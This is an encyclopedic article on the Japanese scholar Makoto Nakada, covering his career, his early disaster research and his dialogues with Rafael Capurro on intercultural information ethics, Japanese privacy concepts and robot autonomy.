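# Makoto Nakada: career and work in intercultural information ethics

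## Who is Makoto Nakada, and how did he come to information ethics?

Makoto Nakada (仲田誠) is a Japanese social psychologist and professor emeritus of the University of Tsukuba. Some writers misspell his name as 中田誠, which sounds the same. He first researched disasters and the mass media. Readers outside Japan know him mostly for later work in English on how Japanese people understand privacy, the internet and robots. He wrote some of it with the philosopher Rafael Capurro, who founded the International Center for Information Ethics (ICIE), a scholarly network, in 1999.

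Information ethics is the study of the moral questions that arise when people make, share and control information, including on computers and the internet, such as whether an employer may read its staff's email. Intercultural information ethics (IIE) is the branch concerned with how these questions, and the concepts people use to answer them, differ between cultures. For example, a European lawyer may see privacy as a right that an individual holds against everyone else. A researcher in IIE would ask whether people in Japan, China or Thailand think of the individual in that way.

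### Education and posts

Nakada studied social psychology at the University of Tokyo. He finished his undergraduate course in 1977 and left the graduate school in 1984, according to *NAKADA Makoto*, a University of Tsukuba staff page with contents from May 2018. The page lists only one degree, a master's in sociology. He may also have completed doctoral courses without submitting a thesis, as Japanese scholars of his generation often did, but this is a guess based on the seven years between those dates.

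Most of the dates for his posts come from *仲田 誠 Nakada Makoto*, his entry in KAKEN, Japan's national database of research grants. The entry's list of past posts comes from grant records, so he may have held posts during the gaps in the table below. The month he left Tsukuba comes from *仲田 誠*, his June 2024 profile in researchmap, a national directory of researchers. Years without a month are mostly Japanese fiscal years, which start in April.

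| Years | Post | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–86 | Gap | Two articles of 1985 in the journal of Matsuyama University of Commerce suggest that he was already there |
| 1987–88 | Associate professor, Matsuyama University of Commerce | KAKEN |
| 1989–94 | Gap | researchmap has a career entry for 1993–94 |
| 1995 | Associate professor, Faculty of Social and Information Studies, Gunma University | KAKEN |
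| 1996–2004 | Gap, in which he moved to Tsukuba | Articles in Gunma's bulletin up to March 1998, then one in a Tsukuba journal |
| By October 2004 to March 2019 | University of Tsukuba, as professor by 2007 at the latest | KAKEN, researchmap |
| From 2019 | Professor emeritus, University of Tsukuba | University of Tsukuba, KAKEN |
| 2021–22, and again in 2025 | Research staff (研究推進員), Meiji University, Tokyo | KAKEN |

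The English version of *Nakada Makoto 仲田 誠*, his entry in the KAKEN database, lists his Gunma post as "assistant professor." The Japanese title is 助教授, then the rank directly below full professor, so "associate professor" is the better translation.

None of these profiles gives the year he arrived at Tsukuba. In March 1998 he was still publishing in Gunma's bulletin. The next article in the same series, which discusses newspaper stories from September 1998, came out in a Tsukuba journal of philosophy. University journals of this kind mostly print work by their own staff, so he had probably moved by the time that article appeared, though the only evidence is where he published.

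Under Meiji University's 2006 rules for appointing research staff (*明治大学研究推進員及び研究支援者の採用等に関する規程*), a person with Nakada's Meiji title, 研究推進員, typically works on a particular project for a fixed term, under a project leader who belongs to Meiji. The title is not an ordinary professorship and does not imply a full-time job. One of its five grades, visiting researcher, requires no employment contract. KAKEN does not give Nakada's grade, so the post could be a paid job or little more than an affiliation.

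His Meiji affiliation is probably with the small Centre for Business Information Ethics. The centre's *About the centre* lists him as a research associate, but still under his Tsukuba affiliation. Two of the centre's research fellows hold posts in the same Meiji organisation under which KAKEN lists him, and he took part in a project on information ethics in organisations that the centre's director, Kiyoshi Murata, led from 2012 to 2017. The 2025 listing is the latest evidence of any post. His most recent publications in the database, on robots, artificial intelligence and machine learning, date from 2023.

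### Disasters and newspapers

In May 1978, Nakada published one of his first articles, a "uses and gratifications" study of lifestyle and fashion magazines, in the Japanese newspaper association's monthly. This type of research examines what people get out of a medium, whereas older research had focused on the medium's effects on them.

He then worked on emergencies for several years, most of it as a graduate student. The University of Tsukuba lists two co-written books on earthquake prediction and how society reacts to it (1979 and 1981), and another on social approaches to disaster. He studied the people passing through the underground shopping arcade at Yaesu, beside Tokyo Station, and wrote about how residents evacuated when a chemicals warehouse burned in the city of Obu. He also reported on a survey about the *saigaikan* (災害観), or view of what a disaster is, among people living in areas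 that disasters strike repeatedly. A 1982 work is titled *Disasters and the Japanese* (災害と日本人).

In September 1983 he published an article on how newspapers had explained the flood in Nagasaki and whom they had blamed. It appeared in a monthly for the fire service, and the Obu article had appeared in another fire-service magazine, so he was writing for emergency workers as well as academics. Nakada was interested in how people other than hydrologists explained the flood, and newspapers that looked for someone to blame were making a moral judgement.

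The word "ethics" appears soon afterwards in the title of his 24-page article *Freedom of the press and the ethics of the mass media* (報道の自由とマスコミの倫理), published in 1985 in the journal of Matsuyama University of Commerce. A second article that year dealt with "limited effects", the theory that the mass media change fewer minds than people suppose. Researchers were then starting to rate media influence more highly again. In 1987 and 1988 he belonged to a national project on "disaster culture" in disaster-prone regions.

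The 1985 article is the closest he came to information ethics in his early career. Press ethics and information ethics overlap a good deal, since both concern who may publish what about whom. But he was writing about newspapers and broadcasters, not yet about computers.

### *The Pathology of the Information Society*

Computers entered Nakada's research at Gunma. He is listed in KAKEN as a member of a project there, led by Toshio Kurosu, on young people and the changing information environment. A project summary in KAKEN (1997) matches it in place, date and subject. The researchers surveyed 3,200 school pupils, university students and other residents of Gunma prefecture in 1995. Among the ordinary citizens, 68% did not know how to use a personal computer and 10% used one almost every day, but more than 60% said they were interested in multimedia. As drawbacks of an information society, 62%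 named a flood of information and 53% a rise in information crime.

In his own writing from these years, Nakada attacked this enthusiasm. The central work was his book *The Pathology of the Information Society* (情報社会の病理学), published by Suna Shobo in 1997. He also wrote a series of articles on the information society and self-realisation, which show what he meant by "pathology". The second, *情報社会と自己実現(2)* (1996), is about a crisis in people's "sense of reality". In the third, *モノ的情報・コト的情報* (1998), he distinguishes "reality", which has almost nothing to do with meaning, from "actuality", the world as it matters to someone, bound up with beliefs and emotions. He argues that a mind without a sense of actuality falls ill, and he counts "the myth of Information-Society" among the illnesses. His "pathology" therefore includes the belief that computers will fulfil us, as well as crime and overload.

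The fourth part, Nakada's *「モノ的人間観」と情報社会論*, has the fullest argument, and he cites the 1997 book there for several of his main ideas. The title includes a phrase he coined, the "thing-like view of human beings", meaning a picture of a person as a robot with a computer inside. He thinks mainstream theories of the information society rest on this picture. He says only someone who already held it could equate the spread of computers with the progress of humanity.

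He contrasts this picture with what he calls "whole knowing" (全体知), the ability to grasp what a situation means as a whole. Computers use "part knowing", which adds up separate elements. Most of his evidence comes from neurology and psychiatry. One patient could read a newspaper and recognise a toy car, but could not tell faces apart, and kept bowing to the same person in the street. Other patients can copy a drawing of a key accurately without knowing what they have drawn, although they recognise the object once they touch it. Nakada also borrows an example from the psychiatrist Nobuo Nakayasu, in which someone sees a wallet lying in the road and must both recognise it as a wallet and realise that somebody must have dropped it. Nakayasu held that people with schizophrenia who have delusions get the first right and the second wrong.

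Nakada also argues that if emotion is part of knowing, comparing the brain to a computer fails from the start. Animals that lose the part of the brain most closely tied to emotion can still see, but what they see no longer means anything to them. Monkeys in this condition, for example, will calmly bite a live snake.

The cases support only part of the argument. They show that recognising a shape and understanding it are separable, but not that no mechanism could do both. A defender of the computer model could reply that such a model predicts damage to separate components. Machines have since become good at recognising faces, which weakens the claim about wholes more than the claim about feeling. Nakada presents "whole knowing" as a hypothesis and admits that he has often only pointed to where a problem lies.

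The last pages are more relevant to his later work. There he turns from the mind to the news of September 1998. Long-Term Capital Management, an American investment fund with two Nobel laureates in economics among its partners, had nearly collapsed. The Japanese police were warning about computer crime, and a newspaper had described a new virus that let intruders read other people's email and steal pictures from the cameras attached to their computers. Nakada treats these as the results of systems that leave out human feeling. He takes up the economist Keishi Saeki's suggestion that markets depend on morals, custom and common sense, which prices do not reflect, and adds that the same is probably true of the information society.

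He does not call any of this information ethics, but he is now writing about privacy, online harm, and the idea that a technology rests on a shared world of meaning that its designers overlook. In his later work he calls this world *seken*, a Japanese term for the traditional life-world of shared meanings and human relations.

### Warnings from heaven

An older idea, *tenken-ron* (天譴論), may connect the disaster research to the ethics. It is the belief that a disaster is heaven's warning to, or punishment of, human beings. In *災害の民俗的イメージ* (2005), the folklorist Tatsuhiko Sakurai explains that in popular tradition an earthquake or a flood is never simply inexplicable, because its cause lies in the human world. People read it as heaven's punishment, or as the work of evil spirits or monsters. On this view, a flood has a moral cause as well as a physical one, and its victims have to ask how they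 have been living.

Nakada made part of the connection himself. By 2011 at the latest, he was treating the meaning of a disaster and the meaning of privacy as parts of one subject. On 31 May 2011, less than three months after the great earthquake and tsunami in north-eastern Japan, he gave a paper in the United States on Japanese views of privacy and robots "before and after" the disaster. On 24 June he spoke at Toyo University in Tokyo on heaven's warning and fate in present-day Japan. KAKEN lists both talks under one grant, for a comparative study of how people see life, society and the internet. The keywords for his own projects include *tenken-ron* alongside information ethics and robot ethics, and the title of a 2017 article groups robots, disasters and privacy under the "view of *seken* and fate".

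The disaster research of the 1980s may have led Nakada to information ethics. This is an inference, but an attractive one, because the 1982 survey of people's views of disaster and the later surveys of their views on privacy and robots follow the same plan. They take something that engineers or lawyers regard as settled and examine what it means to the people who live with it. The Nagasaki article fits too, since newspapers that assign blame for a flood are doing something similar to *tenken-ron* in secular form.

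The publication dates support this connection less clearly. None of the books on Tsukuba's list between 1988 and 2010 mentions disaster in its title. They deal with sociology, modernity, American culture, the information society and the media, and disaster seems to return as a main theme only with the earthquake of 2011. Nakada may have seen the connection in retrospect. A more ordinary explanation for the change of subject is that in the mid-1990s he was working in a faculty of social and information studies just as the internet reached the Japanese public. Probably both contributed, since his job would explain the topic and his earlier work on disasters would explain the kind of question he asked about it. He formally entered the field in 2004, the year he gives for the start of his ICIE membership.

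### Teaching and administration at Tsukuba

The University of Tsukuba scheduled Nakada to teach "Information Ethics and Robo-ethics 1" from October to December 2018, in his last academic year there. Roboethics is the study of the moral questions raised by robots and by people's dealings with them. His timetable that year also included broader courses on the information society, media and culture, comparative culture, visual culture, and Japanese society and advertising. In May 2012 he gave a public lecture on what research on robots had taught him about the Japanese imagination, as part of a series on "Cool Japan", and in 2015 he taught at a citizens' college run by Ibaraki prefecture.

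He did a lot of administrative work, mostly in Japanese studies. He sat on the steering committee of the graduate programme in international Japanese studies from April 2007 and headed the programme from April 2011 to March 2013. He became head a few weeks after the earthquake, and in 2012 the programme published a volume on the disaster that included his surveys of survivors and students. From 2014 he chaired the committee considering how to reorganise the programme, and from 2015 he ran two of the university's degree programmes in the field, one after the other. His colleagues and many of his students at Tsukuba were therefore specialists in Japan, and he had to find specialists in information ethics largely through conferences and networks abroad.

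## How did he work with Rafael Capurro and the International Center for Information Ethics?

Rafael Capurro is a philosopher from Montevideo, Uruguay, who has spent most of his working life in Germany. He joined a documentation centre for nuclear research in Karlsruhe in 1972, wrote his first pieces on information ethics there in the early 1980s, and was a professor in Stuttgart from 1986 to 2009. He draws mainly on Martin Heidegger, who held that people are involved in a shared world before any of them can observe it as a separate mind. Nakada's criticism of the "thing-like view of human beings" is similar, but he credits Japanese writers for his ideas about information, especially the critic Hideo Kobayashi and the psychiatrist Bin Kimura. So the two men agreed on much from the start and mostly disagree about what follows from it.

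The ICIE began as a small group of Capurro's friends and colleagues and grew to more than 300 members, according to the ICIE's archive. It organises symposia and has published a book series and, since 2004, a journal, the *International Review of Information Ethics*. Jared Bielby in Canada and Rachel Fischer in South Africa took over from Capurro in 2018, and the University of Alberta was the centre's official host for a time. In *Global Information Ethics* (2023), a lecture to a Japanese academic society, Capurro said that Ibict, a Brazilian institute for information in science and technology, had taken the lead. The centre's website is on Ibict's domain.

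### First contacts

Neither Nakada nor Capurro seems to have published an account of how they met. Capurro first went to Japan in 1998, as a guest of a library science university in Tsukuba that later became part of the University of Tsukuba. In Weng's interview *Quest for Roboethics*, Capurro names two Japanese professors he talked to on that trip, neither of them Nakada.

The University of Tsukuba staff page of Leslie Tkach-Kawasaki, who studies political campaigning, lists a "2nd ICIE Symposium", shared with Nakada and others, under January 2002. This probably refers to the symposium on the digital divide held in Augsburg, Germany, on 3–5 October 2002, which is second in the ICIE's own list, rather than to an early ICIE meeting in Japan. "January" is probably a placeholder, since most of the books on the same page are also dated to that month. The group probably wrote something for Augsburg,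 though it is unclear whether any of them travelled there.

Nakada and Capurro had certainly met by June 2003, when Nakada invited Capurro to a workshop in Tsukuba. In 2016 Capurro wrote in *Information Cultures in the Digital Age*, his replies to a volume in his honour, that they had been working together for ten years. He was presumably rounding, or counting from their 2006 e-mails.

The visits below come from Capurro's page on his activities in Japan and from the ICIE's list. ReGIS is the Research Group on the Information Society, Nakada's group at Tsukuba.

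| Date | Occasion in Tsukuba |
|---|---|
| 5–7 June 2003 | Joint workshop of ReGIS and Capurro's university in Stuttgart |
| 3–6 October 2007 | Capurro speaks to ReGIS on "The Thought of Information Ethics" |
| 30 September – 6 October 2009 | A talk, a symposium on ethics and robotics, and the first Japanese-Chinese symposium on intercultural information ethics |
| 4–5 October 2012 | Workshop on privacy and publicness in East and West, organised with the ICIE |
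| 23 January 2015 | Symposium on roboethics, with the Friedrich Ebert Foundation |

Capurro lists the 2012 workshop under a trip he dates to 2013, the year he and Nakada published a report on the workshop.

### From Karlsruhe to the handbook

On 4 October 2004, the year he joined the ICIE, Nakada spoke at the centre's symposium *Localizing the Internet*, held at the Center for Art and Media in Karlsruhe. His half-hour talk on the internet within *seken* drew on surveys of what Japanese people valued and what the internet meant to them. Capurro had opened the meeting that morning with a lecture called "Intercultural Information Ethics", a label he says he created for the occasion. In *The Promising Field of Intercultural Information Ethics* (2007), Capurro writes that some fifty researchers from twenty countries attended, and calls it the first international academic meeting mainly about this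 subject. He adds that older conference series had already touched on it. Nakada had contributed to one of those, on cultural attitudes towards technology, four months before the symposium.

In 2005 the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published two articles back to back, one by Nakada and his colleague Takanori Tamura on Japanese conceptions of privacy and one by Capurro on privacy from an intercultural perspective. Both grew out of an earlier dialogue between the authors.

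Nakada and Capurro had a longer e-mail exchange from June 2006 to February 2007, which became the basis of a chapter on the public/private debate in the *Handbook of Research in Technoethics* (2009). The full exchange is online as *Intercultural Information Ethics*. It is a better guide to how the two worked than their later dialogues, whose English a friend of Capurro's polished, because it keeps the hesitations and unanswered questions.

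Nakada dates his work as an editor of the centre's journal from 2007, and the editorial *On IRIE Vol. 28* (2020) names him as one of four editors who helped the journal through its first fifteen years. How much editing he did is unclear. In 2008 Tsukuba's university press published his Japanese translation of an essay by Capurro on China's information society. Tadashi Takenouchi had translated another of Capurro's essays the year before. In June 2009 Nakada sat with Capurro and Johannes Britz on a panel for the centre's tenth anniversary.

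### Did Japan have an information ethics before 1868?

The e-mails begin on 16 June 2006, when Capurro had been reading an article by Shunya Yoshimi on *jouhou* (情報), the Japanese word for "information". Yoshimi split the word into *jou*, which can mean mind or feeling, and *hou*, which can mean reporting. Capurro asked whether Japan had old texts that critically examined the moral rules for distributing messages.

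Nakada replied the next day that Yoshimi's analysis was rather superficial. Scholars in the Meiji era, the period of modernisation that began in 1868, had to invent words for imported ideas, and they used *jouhou* for several foreign terms, mostly military ones. The combination of *jou* and *hou* was fairly arbitrary. He thought today's usage came from American and European talk of an "information society" in the 1970s and 1980s. He answered Capurro's question by saying that "there is no history of information ethics in our cultural tradition". Before Meiji, he said, Japan had no newspapers, legislature or freedom of speech, though he added that some freedom of thought had existed under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1868), when many leading scholars and artists came from the lower classes.

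Capurro answered that they meant different things by "information ethics". He conceded that it belongs mainly to the modern era if it is about freedom of speech. But every society has rules about who may send, receive or withhold which messages, and he called these rules an "information morality". He defined information ethics as reflection on such rules, in writing or in oral tradition, whether or not a modern reader would call it critical. By that definition, its history includes some of what Confucius and Lao Tse thought about how people should communicate.

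Capurro probably has the stronger argument about definitions, since a village that punishes gossip has rules about information even without a newspaper. But this does not show that Japan has a history of information ethics, because by his own definition that requires reflection on the rules, and the thinkers he named were Chinese. He agreed that the research would be hard, and he could not do it himself because he does not read Japanese.

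Nakada did not take up the definition, and in his next e-mail, sent the same day, he moved on to Heidegger. But in November he described how people under the Tokugawa followed strict Confucian or samurai norms in public work and turned in private to poetry, where those norms did not apply. This separation is a rule about what people may say and where, much like the rules Capurro had in mind, although neither of them made the connection.

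They had a similar exchange that October about Mixi, a Japanese social network whose users could join only through an existing member and chose who could read their diaries. Nakada thought the diarists were trying to be "pure", or free of ego, while borrowing lines from commercial pop songs such as "Look at me! I am here!" Capurro saw a contradiction and proposed resolving it in Nakada's own terms. He suggested that young Japanese might stand where three worlds cross: *seken*, *shakai* (the modernised, Westernised side of society) and *ikai* (what ordinary social life shuts out). Nakada replied that he could not say, but he suspected that *ikai* was invisible from inside Mixi because such networks keep out strangeness and conflict.

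### Telephones and *The Tale of Genji*

Capurro and Nakada's next dialogue, *A Dialogue on Intercultural Angeletics* (2011), is about what Capurro calls "angeletics", a theory of messages and messengers, from the Greek for messenger. It starts with some Japanese schools that were considering banning mobile phones because pupils used them for bullying and worse. Nakada first wanted to know why the phones were so attractive. Part of his answer is the "phatic function", the linguist Roman Jakobson's term for talk that only keeps a channel open, such as "can you hear me?" Nakada thought young people in Japan suffered from "phatic overload". They kept checking that they were in touch but had little else to tell each other.

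Such talk, he argued, maintains a *ba*, or "place", the shared setting without which no message means anything. Capurro used this idea to criticize the engineer Claude Shannon's well-known diagram of communication, in which a channel connects a separate sender and receiver. He said the diagram works for human beings only because they already share a world, which it leaves out. Nakada agreed with most of this, but had a reservation about how Capurro reversed the usual order by putting the message first and the human messenger second. Nakada thought that a poet like Basho wrote from a situation in which frog, pond and listener were not yet separate, rather than reversing anything.

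He also said that no scholars around him were interested in this kind of discussion, though some of his students were. That helps explain why he continued it with a philosopher in Germany.

Towards the end, Capurro brings in *The Tale of Genji*, Murasaki Shikibu's early eleventh-century court novel. Princess Asagao, in mourning, receives letters and presents from Prince Genji and does not know whether to answer. If Genji is too familiar, she will end the correspondence. Capurro observes that Murasaki makes such moral dilemmas explicit. Although he does not refer back to 2006, he now has what he lacked then, a Japanese text that reflects on the rules for sending messages and predates the Meiji era by more than eight centuries. It is only one example, and from a novel, but it counts against Nakada's flat denial. Nakada accepted the example but added that Genji lives both among fixed rules and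 in a chaos where he can break them.

### Is a robot a "what" or a "who"?

Robots appear briefly in the 2011 dialogue. Nakada cites an experiment by Mariko Narumi and Michita Imai in which a robot offered people cake, and those who heard a friendly voice tended to eat some. He also mentions studies in which some autistic patients communicated more easily with robots than with people. He concludes that in this sense "the distinction between fake and real is not so important".

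Two years later, the distinction was the main subject of Nakada and Capurro's *An Intercultural Dialogue on Roboethics* (2013). The dialogue appeared in *The Quest for Information Ethics and Roboethics in East and West*, a report they edited for ReGIS and the ICIE. The report also has essays by Capurro and the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom, a study of Japan, China and Thailand, and an account of the 2012 workshop.

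Capurro writes, "Robots are not a self or a 'who', but a what". In his view, people become a "who" by dealing with one another in a shared world, knowing that they were born and will die. A robot has no world in this sense, so he considers its moral responsibility an imaginary problem and asks instead what place people should give robots in their lives. He adds that the Western debate is irrelevant to the Japanese, whose way of being does not rest on the subject-object dichotomy, the picture of a mind separate from the world it observes. Nakada is less sure that tradition has settled the matter. He says old ideas such as oneness might help, but someone would have to turn them into "newer and more practical methods and terms".

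Nakada agrees that people differ from robots, and he uses specific cases to find out how. He had asked a roboticist at Tsukuba whether robots experience optical illusions, and the roboticist said no. Capurro was pleased with this answer. He said that we can be deceived because we always see things *as* something, and so can see them as something else.

Nakada then raised two difficulties. He said that people with schizophrenia escape many common illusions, yet they live and face death like everyone else. If illusion required only openness to life and death, they should have the same illusions. The second difficulty was the rubber hand illusion. In the usual experiment, someone strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand in the same rhythm, and the person starts to feel that the rubber hand is their own while knowing that it is not. Capurro replied that the person can recognise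 the illusion as an illusion, and that it is possible because the human body is already "out there" in the world, not shut inside a mind. He said that people with schizophrenia are also out in the world but cannot gather what they meet there into an independent self. He admitted that he could not tell whether the cause was organic or a trauma.

Nakada's next point is harder to answer. The body schema is the brain's working model of the body, and it can stretch to include a tool. Nakada cites Japanese roboticists who had tried to build something like it into a machine. He then turns to the neuroscientist Sarah-Jayne Blakemore's account of how people know that their actions are their own:

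1. The brain sends a command to the muscles and keeps a copy of it.
2. From the copy it predicts what the movement will feel like.
3. It compares the prediction with what the senses report. If they match, the person feels that the movement was their own. A mismatch suggests an outside cause.

This comparison seems to go wrong in patients who believe that someone else controls their movements. Nakada divides the process among three "subjects": A gives the command, B receives the sensations, and C compares the two. He thinks C is inseparable from human existence in time and space. But he also mentions "autonomous" robots that can compare a copy of a command with feedback from their sensors. This is awkward if C's work is part of what makes someone a "who", because a machine can do some of that work.

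Capurro objected to the description, not the science. He thought it treats people as devices for processing signals and so assumes from the start that there is no difference between "what" and "who". He said a robot's memory is only data stored in the present, whereas a person's body extends into the past and the future. If robots ever came to understand being as people do, he said, "then they will not be robots any more".

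With this last reply, if anything that became a "who" would by definition stop being a robot, no discovery about robots could count against his position. But the definition gives no way to determine whether a particular machine has become a "who". His remark about learning has a similar weakness. He allowed that robots can learn only within limits and conditions that people set, but children also learn within limits they did not set.

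Each man made concessions. Nakada said that he used the language of subject and object because most writers on robots use it, and only to get beyond it. Capurro called this "a good tactic", although he thought the dichotomy "wrong as such". Nakada still held that the distinction between an inner and an outer world was useful in some cases, such as explaining schizophrenia. Capurro granted that human beings are self-organising systems, like other organisms, as well as selves, and he qualified his claim about human uniqueness with "as far as we know". They did not settle what subject C is, or what would follow if a robot had one. Capurro ended by proposing another dialogue, on the difference between the natural and the artificial.

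The title of the January 2015 symposium at Tsukuba, *Robo-Ethics and "Mind-Body-Schema" of Human and Robot*, included the subject that Nakada had pressed. A workshop that October, also on the ICIE's list, dealt with business ethics, innovation and "mind-body unification". Around this time Capurro became a senior fellow of Tsukuba's graduate school of humanities and social sciences, from 2014 to 2019 according to one of his web pages and from 2015 to 2017 according to another. A second report under both men's names followed in 2017. Capurro's page on his work in Japan does not list it, and it is unclear whether it contains the dialogue he had proposed.

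## What does he argue about privacy and robots in Japan?

Nakada thinks that people in Japan live in two social worlds at once, the traditional *seken* and the Westernised *shakai*. Laws and individual rights belong to shakai. The word *seken* is more than a thousand years old and joins *se* (this passing world) to *ken* (a space in between). Nakada explains in *Japanese and East Asian values as alternative world views* (2021) that seken draws on Buddhism, Confucianism and Shinto, and on memories of wars and disasters. His third term, *ikai*, covers what ordinary social life shuts out, such as violent death. People find it both dangerous and attractive.

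Nakada and Tamura applied these terms to privacy in *Japanese conceptions of privacy* (2005). Capurro's companion piece, *Privacy. An Intercultural Perspective* (2005), quotes Nakada and discusses their main example.

### A homicide in Tsuchiura

The example is a killing in Tsuchiura, a city next to Tsukuba. The media published personal details about the case, and Nakada's students wanted to know more about the circumstances.

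From the perspective of shakai, the people involved are individuals with a right to privacy, so the details should stay private unless the public has a good reason to know them. In seken, the circumstances are part of what the event means. Capurro explains this through the psychiatrist Bin Kimura, who held that a Japanese person's identity is "discontinuous" and depends on situations and relationships. If so, understanding who the killer is requires learning about the relationships around the crime, which violates what a Western reader would call privacy. From the perspective of ikai, the killing breaks into ordinary life from outside, which both frightens and fascinates people.

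Nakada says that a single television channel may switch between these views, following shakai in its formal reports and seken, and sometimes ikai, in its popular programmes. A newspaper may likewise defend privacy on one page and violate it on another, in a story presented as a tragedy. On this account, its editors are not simply hypocrites, because their readers also hold both standards.

Capurro points out that Western newspapers, and not only the tabloids, are also full of such details, so an appetite for them is not specifically Japanese. Any difference would have to lie in why people want to know them, and the curiosity of some students in Tsukuba is weak evidence for that.

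### Denial of self

Nakada's argument about privacy rests on *mushi* (無私), selflessness or "denial of self". He argues that privacy in the West protects the self, which people regard as the most precious thing they have. Japanese tradition gives the self a negative value, and it makes no sense to protect something that one ought to deny. So when Japanese people discuss privacy as an individual right, they are speaking from the perspective of shakai. In seken, they protect the rules that hold between people.

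The older Japanese words *ohyake* (roughly "public") and *watakushi* ("private") complicate this. Private things rank lower than public ones, and Nakada warns against treating watakushi as another name for Western individualism. He also thinks privacy problems sometimes belong to shakai and sometimes to seken, a more cautious position than the argument about mushi suggests.

Capurro doubts that the contrast is so sharp. Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the demand that people act only on rules that could hold for everyone, also requires them to set their own preferences aside. Mushi also doesn't have to mean giving in to the group. In 2021 Nakada cited Kouichiro Hioki's view that Japanese people live in several social contexts at once, and so can escape the pressure of any one of them.

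A bigger problem is that mushi is an ideal. People can admire selflessness and still hide their debts from the neighbours.

### Do the critics contradict him?

Mizutani, Dorsey and Moor, in *The internet and Japanese conception of privacy* (2004), distinguish a minimal conception of privacy, which they believe Japan shares with other societies, from richer conceptions that reflect particular cultures. They think countries can build common policies on the shared minimum, but that the internet will not have robust privacy protection until countries agree on a richer conception. This limits Nakada's claim without contradicting it, because he is describing a rich conception and can accept that people everywhere want to keep some things private.

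Adams, Murata and Orito (2009) go further in *The Japanese Sense of Information Privacy*, rejecting as an "academic myth" the idea that the Japanese lack a sense of privacy. They trace the myth back at least to the anthropologist Ruth Benedict, who in 1946 pointed to the thin walls of Japanese houses. Adams and colleagues reply that such writers confused physical privacy with information privacy, meaning limits on who may learn and pass on facts about a person. Thin walls made those limits more necessary. They describe an "as-if" tradition, a concept they take from Mizutani and colleagues, in which people who overhear something behave as if they had not. When a couple quarrels, for example, the rest of the household carries on as though the marriage were sound, unless one of the two asks for help.

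They also describe how information travels outwards from the self to close family, then to the in-group (*uchi*), familiar outsiders (*soto*) and strangers. People generally reveal less as the distance grows, except to strangers, since it is fairly safe to confide in someone you will never meet again. Computer networks have made confiding in strangers less safe. Adams and colleagues therefore see Japan's data protection laws as a response to the failure of older Japanese norms, rather than simply the adoption of a foreign practice.

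Much of this fits Nakada's account. The as-if rule looks like a rule of seken, because it protects the peace of the household as well as the couple. Adams and colleagues say they do not consider other models wrong. Nakada's co-author Tamura had found something similar in an online survey, reported in *Japanese Feeling for Privacy* (2004). Tamura expected concern for privacy to be associated with individualism, but it was associated instead with variables about the "in-between" and about breaches of reciprocity. That suggests a real concern for privacy that grows out of relationships.

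The two sides disagree about the self and about whether privacy law came from outside Japan. Adams and colleagues hold that people in Japan have an inner self and need, as strongly as people in the West, to keep certain things even from those closest to them. If that is right, people in Japan do protect the self, and mushi describes how they justify their rules better than it describes how they behave. Adams and colleagues have the better case on both points, because a custom of pretending not to have heard is hard to explain unless somebody wanted to keep something private.

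### Ba, aida and koto

The title of Nakada's 2008 book, *Media and Ikai* (メディアと異界), pairs ikai with the mass media, his subject since the 1970s. This fits his 2005 argument that television shows people what ordinary life shuts out. In 2021 he makes a similar point in different terms, discussing *muen*, the historian Yoshihiko Amino's term for sanctuaries outside normal social ties, and the anthropologist Masao Yamaguchi's idea of Noh as a theatre for "others" such as ghosts and defeated rebels. He had already drawn on both scholars in 2005 when writing about ikai. But by 2010 *ba* was becoming his central term, and robots his main example.

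Nakada takes *ba*, or *basho* ("place"), from the philosopher Kitaro Nishida. In a sentence such as "the pond is quiet", traditional Western logic starts with the pond and attaches quietness to it. Nishida started with the predicate, which he understood as the field of experience in which both the pond and the listener appear. In a 1911 book, he had already used the term "pure experience" for experience before any division between observer and object, and he published his essay on basho in 1926. Nakada adds that ba is where people become aware of the process by which pond and listener appear, so that consciousness observes itself as well as the pond.

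*Aida*, or "in-between", comes from Kimura, who had read Nishida and Heidegger. *Aida* is where people interact with each other and with things, and Kimura thought this interaction matters more in Japanese culture than the individual subject does. He applied the idea to guilt, arguing that Europeans feel guilty before a power above them, while Japanese people feel guilty towards something in the space between them.

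*Koto* is an event in which things and feelings form a whole. Its opposite is *mono*, a thing considered as an object. For example, a teacup on a shelf is mono, while drinking from it with an old friend is koto. Nakada used both terms in the title of his 1998 article on information. In 2012 he applied them to robots, treating the machine's body as mono and the movement that emerges from it as koto.

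Other Japanese scholars use these ideas for quite different purposes. The philosopher Keiichi Noe, for example, draws on them in *"Place" and "Between-ness"* to try to reunite the specialised sciences.

### Why robot "autonomy" is not a lively topic

In *Autonomous Robots and Ba*, Nakada (2012) begins by observing that few people in Japan seemed interested in roboethics, and even fewer in whether robots are autonomous. When he asked students in his information ethics classes, they said they could not see why it mattered. He also cites Naho Kitano, who found that Japanese robot researchers focused mostly on engineering.

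His explanation goes roughly like this:

1. To ask whether a robot is autonomous or responsible is to ask whether it has what makes someone a separate subject.
2. That question seems urgent to people who begin with a subject on one side and a world of objects on the other.
3. Japanese thought, as he reads it, begins with a shared ba in which the two are not yet separate.
4. The question therefore reaches Japan as an import, and belongs to shakai.

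Capurro stated the last step most directly in his 2013 dialogue with Nakada, and both agreed that it was important. In 2021 Nakada concluded that people in Japan and East Asia need terms other than "autonomy" and "responsibility" for these discussions.

A simpler explanation is that Japanese students may not have heard much about roboethics. Researchers introduced the name at a symposium in Sanremo in 2004, so in 2012 the field was eight years old and had started in Europe. Nakada's explanation could still be right, but he would need to show that students remained uninterested once they were familiar with the subject.

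He also criticises the Western debate. The philosopher John Sullins argued that a robot can count as a moral agent if it is autonomous, acts with intentions and shows responsibility towards others. Nakada objects that Sullins explains autonomy only as independence from programmers and operators. He distinguishes five meanings that the word can have in different settings.

| Ba | What one looks at | What happens to "autonomy" |
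|---|---|---|
| Physical things | The robot's movements | It moves without an operator, so it looks autonomous |
| Intentional action | The purposes behind the movements | People set them, so the robot is dependent |
| Physical surroundings | How the robot's body and its environment produce a walking rhythm together | The robot is both autonomous and dependent |
| Shared body schema | Rhythm-generating mechanisms in robots, animals and people | Robots and people have something in common |
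| Self-reflection | The researcher's own values and theories | The answer depends on how aware researchers are of their assumptions |

Nakada thinks that Sullins confuses the setting of physical things with the settings of intention and self-reflection. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who defend a "mindless morality" for artificial agents, consider the agent's surroundings, but Nakada thinks they forget that somebody has to *ascribe* agency to the machine. People are not always autonomous either. In the rubber hand illusion, they cannot help feeling that the rubber hand is theirs.

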